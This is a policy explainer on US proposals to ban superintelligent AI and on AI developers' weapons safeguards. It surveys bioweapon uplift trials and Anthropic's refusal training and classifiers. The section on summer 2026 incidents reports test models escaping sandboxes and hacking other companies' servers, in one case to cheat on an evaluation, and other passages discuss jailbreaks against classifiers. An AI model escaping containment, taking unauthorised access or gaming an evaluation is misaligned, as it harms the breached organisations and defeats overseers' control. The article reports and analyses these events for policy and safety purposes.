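# Banning Superintelligent AI and Relying on AI Companies to Block Weapons of Mass Destruction: The Policy Debate

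## What the two proposals are meant to prevent

In the United States, it is mostly up to AI companies to keep their models from helping anyone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, criticized this arrangement in a social media post on 10 September 2026. "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", he wrote, and he called on Congress to "BAN catastrophic AI uses like creating biological or nuclear weapons". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, covered the post and the report that prompted it, in which the AI company Anthropic described shutting out several users whose biological research it found worrying.

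A week earlier, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had announced a much broader proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI that surpasses human abilities. Casar links the two proposals through nuclear weapons. In Grabien's interview clip *We Should Treat AI as We Treat Biochemical and Nuclear Weapons*, he likened the bill to the Cold War rules against individuals or corporations developing nuclear arms. But the ban on certain uses of AI concerns whether companies' own precautions can keep weapons out of the hands of people who use their models, while the superintelligence ban concerns whether the law should stop anyone from building such AI at all. Someone could distrust the companies on weapons and still think a ban on superintelligence is a mistake, or want the ban while believing that the weapons precautions work well enough.

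### Misuse and loss of control

Casar's post is about misuse, in which someone who wants a weapon uses an AI model to gain some of the skill needed to make one. "Weapons uplift" is how much more that person can do with the model than through patient use of a search engine and a library. A model that only repeats a textbook gives little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because they are the most likely to provide information that a determined amateur could not find or work out alone.

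Companies try to limit uplift with safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, check who holds an account, and protect the model from theft. A company's public promise to do these things is a voluntary commitment if no statute requires it and there is no penalty for breaking it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a recent example. Infosecurity Magazine reported that six large AI companies agreed in it to monitor their models for risks including biosecurity and chemical threats, and to let outside auditors check the controls. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, though President Donald Trump called it morally binding.

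Loss of control means that an AI acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it, even if no one intends harm. People fear this most from superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building it, defines as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In September 2026, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quoted this definition from a petition. The idea dates back at least to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine". Definitions set different thresholds. In the summary of the Sanders and Casar bill, as MeriTalk reported it, an AI qualifies if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so.

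Those who worry about advanced AI argue that people control a machine by understanding what it does, checking its work and correcting it, and that each of these gets harder once the machine is more capable than the people checking it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, says the companies cannot reliably control even their current models, and that later ones will be smarter and harder to understand. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, put the chance of losing control within a few decades at well above 50% if companies race without restraint. These are personal judgements, since nobody has measured such a probability and there is no obvious way to measure it.

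The sceptics CBS News interviewed mostly dispute how soon superintelligence could arrive. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that today's systems come nowhere near general human capabilities, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected AI to take years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence would for now forbid something that nobody can build. But a model far short of superintelligence could still give a competent chemist the one piece of information he lacked to make a chemical weapon.

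Kokotajlo also raised the possibility that superintelligent AI could work exactly as instructed, but for only a handful of people, which fits neither label well. This would be misuse by the AI's owners rather than its customers, and a company's safeguards would offer little protection against the company itself.

### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

Since the autumn of 2026, the term "superintelligence" has been easy to misread. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers whatever the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence covers. That is any machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making "predictions,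 recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which would seem to include a program that recommends films. The order also gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a new legal definition.

The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force coordinates the department's ordinary criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. It has no special mandate to deal with AI smarter than people. The White House accord also concerns models that companies are training and selling today.

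The order binds only the executive branch and does not change statutes or older documents. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on the State Department's and Energy Department's websites in early December. Governor Gavin Newsom of California has ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "super intelligence" for systems that have reached that level or come close. Spelling is a rough guide to which meaning is intended. Two capitalised words generally mean AI of any sort, while the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word to mean hypothetical AI that surpasses humans, which is also the subject of the Sanders and Casar bill.

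### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026 three companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. On 21 July OpenAI said that two of its models had left a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, 2026). The models were running with reduced safeguards and got around the controls that separated them from the internet (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which its model Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. It later reported a fourth.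 Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic said a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported a separate case in which Claude took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error similar to Anthropic's.

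After the incidents, Casar led 21 members of Congress in demanding more information, as the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026) announced on 10 August. Sanders' office cited the incidents as the reason his bill was necessary. Companies test whether a model can break into computers largely because a criminal might ask it to, and they turn safeguards down or off to see the full extent of the ability. The break-ins are therefore weak evidence of how well safeguards hold against a malicious user, but they show that three leading developers failed to keep models inside the boundaries they had set. OpenAI's failure is more troubling because its models worked their way past a barrier, whereas Anthropic's had been given a false account of where they were. None of the incidents involved a weapon of mass destruction.

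The same break-ins illustrate how both dangers grow as models become more capable. A model that is skilled at hacking can use that skill under a thief's direction or with nobody directing it, and the same is true of knowledge of biology. Someone worried about either danger might therefore want to slow AI development as a whole.

The remedies overlap less than the dangers do. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens sits between the model and its customers, so it would not stop a model that acts on its own inside the developer's network, where there may be no customer and no question. A law against using AI to make weapons binds people, but the threat of prison would not deter an AI that has escaped its developers' control. A ban confined to superintelligence would leave every existing model on sale, including any that already gives people dangerous help in making weapons.

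### What criminal law already forbids

Much of what Casar's post demands on misuse is already law, at least for the person who wants the weapon, and using a chatbot does not excuse the crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so, faces up to life in prison. Protective work, genuine research and other peaceful purposes are exempt. The Code's *Prohibited activities* section on chemical weapons covers helpers more broadly, because it bars knowingly assisting any person "in any way". An offender whose action causes a death faces life imprisonment or execution. A separate provision bars anyone from knowingly taking part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon, inside the country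 or outside it.

The word "knowingly" matters a great deal here, as a recent case about teaching shows. Federal law forbids teaching someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that the pupil intends to use the lesson for a violent federal crime. Christopher Arthur, who sold manuals on improvised explosives, was sentenced to 20 years on that charge for training an FBI informant who had told Arthur that he expected federal agents at his house and wanted to be ready for them. In *United States v. Arthur*, Judge Agee (2025) upheld the provision against a free-speech challenge, largely because the knowledge requirement keeps it narrow. The teacher must also have that knowledge at the time of the teaching, according to a passage of the opinion that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) highlighted. A companion provision covers anyone who spreads such information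 broadly, without a particular pupil in mind, but prosecutors must prove that the person intended it to be used for a violent crime.

An AI developer rarely fits either description. Even if a court treated a chatbot's answer as teaching by the company, the company would seldom know what one user among millions was planning. To convict someone of aiding another person's crime, prosecutors also generally have to show that the helper meant the crime to succeed, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers. They showed something close to this intent in the case against the managers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site whose staff rewrote prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. They did not show it in the case against FedEx, which the government alleged had kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings.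 FedEx had treated the pharmacies like any other customer, and the prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A company whose general-purpose model answers students and would-be poisoners in the same way looks much more like FedEx than Backpage.

Prosecutors could also allege recklessness, but probably through a homicide charge, after people had died. Indiana prosecutors tried this against Ford over a fatal fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, and the jury acquitted the company. The threat of prosecution could also discourage companies from testing their models for weapons uplift and monitoring their users, because both produce knowledge that a prosecutor could use against them. A company that does neither can plead ignorance, unless a court decides that it deliberately avoided finding out.

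These criminal statutes do not require a developer to take precautions before anything has gone wrong, such as testing a model before release, making it refuse dangerous requests, checking who its customers are or reporting suspicious ones. The law firm Jones Walker, writing about Florida's criminal inquiry into OpenAI, treated it as unsettled whether AI companies must detect or report even credible threats of violence that users type into their products. Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI, but the guidance is not a new criminal statute, as STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance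 Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) pointed out.

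## Experiments on whether AI helps people make biological weapons

How much the law should demand of AI developers depends partly on how much their models help people make biological weapons. Researchers have been trying to measure this since 2023. Novices with AI now do far better on written tests and plans than novices with only the internet, but the largest trial in a real laboratory found no clear benefit from AI.

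### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial, designed like a drug trial, measures how much an AI model helps people beyond what they can do with the internet alone. Researchers recruit people with little training in biology and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use the model. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and graders score the work without knowing which group it came from. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in other ways, so a difference in scores too large to be chance is probably due to the model.

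Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks instead. Participants practise standard biology techniques in a laboratory, answer difficult written questions, or draft a plan that nobody will carry out. Researchers often turn the model's safeguards down or off, as companies do in hacking tests, so the results show how much help a person could get if the safeguards failed.

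Some of the best-known warnings lack a comparison group. In April 2026 the New York Times reported on conversations in which chatbots gave biosecurity experts detailed advice about pathogens. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one chatbot gave him steps he had not thought to ask for. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Such transcripts can show that a safeguard failed, but not whether the companies are right about the harm, because nobody tried the same thing without the chatbot.

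Researchers summarise a trial in two main ways. The uplift ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, and the difference is the first rate minus the second. If 10 of 100 novices succeed with the internet and 20 of 100 succeed with AI, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 10 percentage points. If the success rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the ratio is still 2, but the difference is only 0.1 percentage points. The difference matters more for public safety, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes.

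Some studies report an odds ratio, which compares the number of successes per failure in two groups and can make a difference look larger than the ratio of their success rates does. With an odds ratio of 4.7, a success rate of 10% would rise to about 34%, which is 3.4 times as high, but a rate of 50% would rise only to about 82%.

### Results on written tests and plans

Early studies found that AI gave people little help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 100 people in early 2024 and found at most a mild benefit from its GPT-4 model, too small to distinguish from chance. The think tank RAND likewise found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI. Both studies used models that are now far out of date.

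Models have since become much better at answering troubleshooting questions about experiments. In 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts, released the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 such questions. About three dozen leading virologists answered portions of it within their own specialities and averaged 22.1%, against 43.8% for the best model of the time. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models score between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. The experts' low score is partly due to strict marking, since a typical question requires picking out every correct statement from a list. The test measures models' knowledge, but it has no novices and no internet-only group, so it does not directly measure how much AI helps people.

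Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans on the main steps and counted critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to make a plan fail. Participants with Claude scored much higher and made far fewer of these errors.

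*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score was 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios do not measure how much more likely anyone became to obtain a weapon, because a plan can score much higher and still contain a mistake that would make it fail. Anthropic called such trials imperfect proxies, but the result contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

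The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap on a narrower task, writing out the steps of a laboratory procedure. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure if they used a frontier model. The uncertainty range was 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. AISI also had some model-written procedures tested in a real laboratory, and they were workable. This answers a common objection to studies that grade only written answers, that graders may reward text that merely looks right. However, AISI did not have the novices carry out the laboratory work.

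In the broadest computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026), 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several leading models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer, which the abstract misdescribes as being "4.16× more accurate". Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, an uplift ratio of roughly 3.5 and a difference of about 12 percentage points. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, slightly above the experts' average.

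The experiment has some weaknesses. Ten participants, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, did most of the short-answer work and simply alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 knew how to program and mostly did one long task each, so the overall figure combines rather different people and problems. But the gap is wide, and it appeared on seven of the eight task sets.

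### The Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the largest test of whether these gains carry over to physical work. The study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people to use either AI and the internet (77) or the internet alone (76). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

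The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure of success, completing the three central tasks. The people who assessed the samples did not know whose they were. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial. The researchers consulted it on parts of the design but did not let it decide them.

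Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the three central tasks. Taken at face value, these results mean that AI slightly lowered the novices' success rate, by 1.4 percentage points, for an uplift ratio of 0.79.

### What four successes against five can rule out

With so few successes, luck could easily have produced a gap of that size in either direction. If three more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38, which would have suggested that AI helps. Hong and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

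The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect. If AI had made novices three times as likely to finish, a result of four against five would have been very surprising. The result is also hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 13% in the AI group. The researchers had planned the trial around a rate of 40.4%, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 27%. Both figures were far too high for novices using mid-2025 models.

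But the trial cannot rule out a doubling or a halving, since ratios of 2 and one half both lie well inside the interval. In percentage points, the true effect could be anywhere from about ten points worse to about seven points better. Hong and colleagues calculated that, given how rarely the internet group succeeded, a trial of this size would have only about a 36% chance of a statistically significant result if AI doubled the odds of finishing. If AI tripled the odds, the trial would still miss the benefit about a quarter of the time. The trial found "no significant difference", but it was too small to reliably detect an effect unless that effect was very large.

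Partial progress is a little more informative, because many more people completed some of the work. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% without AI, and did so about six days sooner. When the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had registered in advance, but it suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

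### Why success on paper and at the bench can diverge

Laboratory work requires different skills of a novice than a written test does. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice in the laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, guess which detail matters and describe it to the model. He may also be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Even on the computer-based tasks in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

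Some of the necessary skill is also tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and which people learn by doing and watching, such as how healthy cells look. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

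A less reassuring explanation for the trial's result is that the models of 2025 often gave bad advice. Joe Torres, the trial's senior author, told the Hindustan Times that the models quickly produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, analyzed what the participants and the models had written to each other. It concluded that frequent errors in the advice were part of the problem, so lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave correct recommendations where the earlier ones had gone wrong.

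If the novices were held back mainly by a lack of manual skill and a trained eye, better chatbots may change little until they can also watch and guide the work. If the main problem was poor advice, a repeat of the trial with current models could turn out differently, because developers have since partly fixed that weakness. The analysis of the transcripts makes the second explanation more likely than it looked in February, but novices with better advice could still fail to complete the experiments, and only a new laboratory trial could show how much difference the advice makes.

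The other laboratory evidence is thin. Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in 2024 and found no uplift, although everyone, including those without AI, did surprisingly well. AISI reported that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the cell-growing task and did not find it. Even a consistent pattern would be weak evidence of uplift, because heavy users may simply be more determined.

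### Later trials and trained scientists

Trials published since then have not resolved the disagreement. In July 2026 Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, reported on 527 non-experts who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Some wrote their plans with an AI model, some worked without one, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. The researchers counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

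Only radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, met that standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four, which was very different from Anthropic's result a year earlier. However, the two trials used different models, scenarios and marking schemes, and a real but moderate improvement could fall short of Amazon's standard. Amazon changed the model's training and filters before release, and in a second round of tests the radiological uplift no longer met the standard.

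The result also depends on what researchers compare a model with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. They had help from either Reflection's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Reflection said that the result was not statistically significant and judged the added risk immaterial. This comparison is a reasonable way to measure what one more release changes, but it does not show how much either model helps compared with the internet. If every developer compares its model with the best one already available, each release can look harmless while the total help keeps growing.

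An international panel of scientists reviews the evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons for governments. In October 2025, in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it called that evidence "limited and contested" and noted that many studies lacked peer review or independent replication. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, the panel wrote that AI lets novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than they could with internet searches, and that it can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. It reported that "some experts" believe AI makes biological or chemical weapons somewhat easier to develop than the internet alone does.

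Trained scientists have received less attention, although they may matter more. Chan and colleagues argue that people with a basic university education in biology could gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Specialists already know the fundamentals and would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with problems. In 2026, Anthropic ran a trial with PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though the graders found none of the plans fully viable.

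AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, could add to this. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how agents can now run some biological design software that used to require a specialist. Experts can also use them to test far more designs than before. This would expand what a skilled person could make, as well as increase the number of people who could make something. Trials with novices cannot detect the effect on skilled people. The large laboratory trial included only beginners, so the evidence on trained scientists comes mainly from written work.

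### Why biology gets most of the attention

Anthropic gives two reasons for putting biology first among the kinds of weapons an AI model might help with. An attack with a contagious virus could spread far beyond the people it first reached, whereas most other weapons have more local effects. The physical barriers are also falling, because made-to-order genetic material is getting cheaper and standard laboratory equipment is easy to buy. If materials are becoming less of an obstacle, more of the remaining difficulty is knowledge, which a chatbot can provide. Anthropic found in July 2025 that every published safety framework from a frontier developer mentioned biological risk.

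Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which good advice cannot supply because producing them takes large industrial plants and governments guard them closely. The nuclear scenario that Gupta and colleagues wrote reflects this by having participants plan how to obtain nuclear material and smuggle it across a border. Graders did not have to consider whether anyone could build a working bomb. The model gave no substantial uplift on that task either.

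Chemical and radiological weapons lie somewhere between. They do not reproduce, so a larger attack generally needs more material, and buying or stealing more gives the authorities more chances to notice. Amazon's result is still a reason to include radiological weapons in testing, because its model exceeded the threshold only in that area, and testing biology alone would have missed it.

### The dispute over how large the risk is

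Sceptics accept that AI helps with planning but doubt that it brings a novice close to a working weapon. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker must complete a long series of steps, most of them physical, and that a failure at any one of them ends the attempt. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance of completing them all is about 0.8%. If AI made one of those steps certain, the chance would rise to about 1.6%. The uplift ratio would be 2, which may sound frightening, but the chance of success would have risen by less than one percentage point.

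The calculation assumes that each step gets one attempt. An attacker with time and money can try again, as the participants in the Active Site trial could. With two independent attempts at each step, the chance of completing all seven rises to about 13%. Real attempts are not independent, since a person who misunderstands a step may fail at it repeatedly, but models are now good at helping people understand what went wrong. Repeated attempts also cost money and may attract attention. Olvera's general point still holds, but the figure of less than 1% depends heavily on its assumptions.

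Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak dispute the sceptics' argument from tacit knowledge in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists, they say that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. Active Site's results partly support both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But over 90% of the same group failed to complete the central tasks, even though they were given the equipment and materials. A real attacker would have to obtain these first, which the trial did not test.

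The control groups are the best reply to another objection, that the dangerous information is already public and so a chatbot adds nothing. The novices without AI in the study by Zhang and colleagues answered only about one question in twenty correctly, despite having the whole internet and many hours. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between receiving a complete answer and trying to assemble one from searches. On only one task set did people without AI do about as well as those with it (58% against 53%), and for that set the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. This supports Götting, and much of AI's help on the other sets may have been in finding the right source. However, this result is less reliable than the others because part of the instructions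 was missing and the models sometimes refused to help.

People also disagree about how many would use AI's help to attempt a biological attack. Such attacks are rare, and David Manheim, who runs a research association concerned with long-term risks, points out that most people have no wish to commit terrorism. Those who do seldom have the necessary training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give the skill to people who have the motive, and that among very many users one will eventually act. His argument could hold even if AI raised the success rate only slightly, as long as enough people tried. Uplift trials cannot show how many would try, because their participants are volunteers who have no wish to hurt anyone.

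## The weapons safeguards Anthropic adopted in May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. It still applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had not used on any earlier release. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision, which the company made under its own policy rather than a statute.

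### Why "cannot rule out" was enough

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. The relevant threshold for the May 2025 safeguards was CBRN-3. A model crosses it if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background, such as an undergraduate degree, in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Models well below the threshold get the baseline protections, called ASL-2.

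Under the policy, Anthropic must apply the stricter level unless it has determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had met that standard. Opus 4 did much better on the weapons-related tasks, including the planning trial with novices, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not come near the threshold.

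It makes sense to require safeguards when a company cannot rule out that a model is dangerous. Tests of dangerous abilities take longest to interpret when a model is close to the threshold, so a company that waited for proof of danger would be selling the model under weaker safeguards in the meantime. Unnecessary safeguards use some computing power and block some harmless questions, but Anthropic said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. It also wanted practice with the safeguards before a later model made them essential. However, the rule depends on the company being candid about what it cannot rule out.

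After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore focused the safeguards on stopping "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get round its safeguards on question after question. The safeguards do not aim to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

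Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledged that the company's protection is weaker if a small amount of guidance is enough. Someone might get a good plan quickly and carry it out without the model. That possibility is hard to dismiss, since novices in Anthropic's own trial wrote much better plans within two days. The policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, which Anthropic took to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, not a guarantee against every path. This reading is defensible, but Anthropic itself wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that it had met it.

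### Refusals and classifiers

The innermost layer is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers show it many such requests and reward it for declining them. Anthropic already did this under ASL-2, but it is not enough by itself. The company noted in 2025 that many publicly known universal jailbreaks could defeat the refusals of most models of the time.

ASL-3 added classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers in real time and block those classified as dangerous. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules describing prohibited, harmless and borderline uses. It then trained the classifiers on large numbers of example requests and answers of each kind, generated by a language model. A user who bypasses the main model's refusals still has to get the request and the answer past the classifiers. When Opus 4 came out, the classifiers covered only biological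 weapons.

Nuclear weapons pose an additional difficulty because governments classify much of the knowledge a company would need to recognise a dangerous question. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, gave Anthropic a set of indicators of a worrying conversation. Anthropic used them to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025. In a preliminary test on a few hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught about 95% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. That is encouraging, but a test with no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts is compatible with a false alarm rate of about 1%, which would be far too high for a chatbot with millions of users.

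### What the classifiers stop and what they cost

A classifier's success at stopping attacks means little without the number of harmless requests it refuses, because a classifier that blocked everything would stop every attack but be useless. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports both figures, along with the computing power used, for the first version, from 2025, and for its successor, from January 2026.

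| | First version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% with no classifier | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The attack figures are not comparable, because the 4.4% comes from automated attacks and the successor's result comes from more than 1,700 hours of work by human testers, who found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype of the first version withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. The 0.38-point increase comes from an updated version, which Anthropic had tested only on artificial examples when it published the figure.

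Anthropic also held a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Their answers usually contained less detail than an unguarded model would have given, though participants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it put on Opus 4 might be easier to beat, because they were smaller than those in the challenge and set to raise fewer false alarms. In automated tests before release, they stopped 98.3% of a set of known successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system.

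The successor needs less computation because it works in two stages. A simple detector called a probe reads the main model's internal signals as it processes a conversation, which adds almost no computation because the model has already produced them. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier, which examines the question and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the new design, reports that the full system uses one-fortieth of the computation needed to run the larger kind of classifier on every exchange.

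### A million false alarms

The two stages also help with a problem in any search for something very rare, which is that false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose users send a billion messages, of which 100 are dangerous, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Even if it catches all 100 dangerous messages, it will also raise about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 10,000 will be real. At the successor's published refusal rate of 0.05%, it would still raise about half a million false alarms, and about one alarm in 5,000 would be real.

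Whether this matters depends on what the company does with an alarm. If it only blocks the answer, it briefly annoys a million users out of a billion. But it could not reasonably close a million accounts or report their owners to the police. Spending five minutes reviewing each alarm would take about 40 employees a full year. A second check helps a great deal. If it kept one in 100 false alarms and 90 of the 100 dangerous messages, about 10,000 false alarms would remain and roughly one alarm in 110 would be real, but the check would miss ten dangerous messages.

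Looking at accounts instead of single messages should also help, because a person who needs dozens of answers to build a weapon will probably set off several alarms. However, a virologist doing legitimate work probably will too. Biologists get more false alarms than most users, so the average rate understates how often they are wrongly flagged. In one of Anthropic's 2025 tests, a classifier wrongly flagged 17.9% of a set of difficult biology questions, and 21.5% after the company had retrained it to resist new jailbreaks.

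### Exemptions for biologists

In 2025, Anthropic exempted some customers from the classifiers after checking that they were legitimate organisations, had basic security and had followed its rules. It kept monitoring them and could turn the classifiers back on. It offered exemptions only to organisations it already had a relationship with, which is a sensible precaution but hard on new laboratories and scientists working alone. An attacker could also steal an exempt customer's credentials to avoid the classifiers, so Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked customer credentials.

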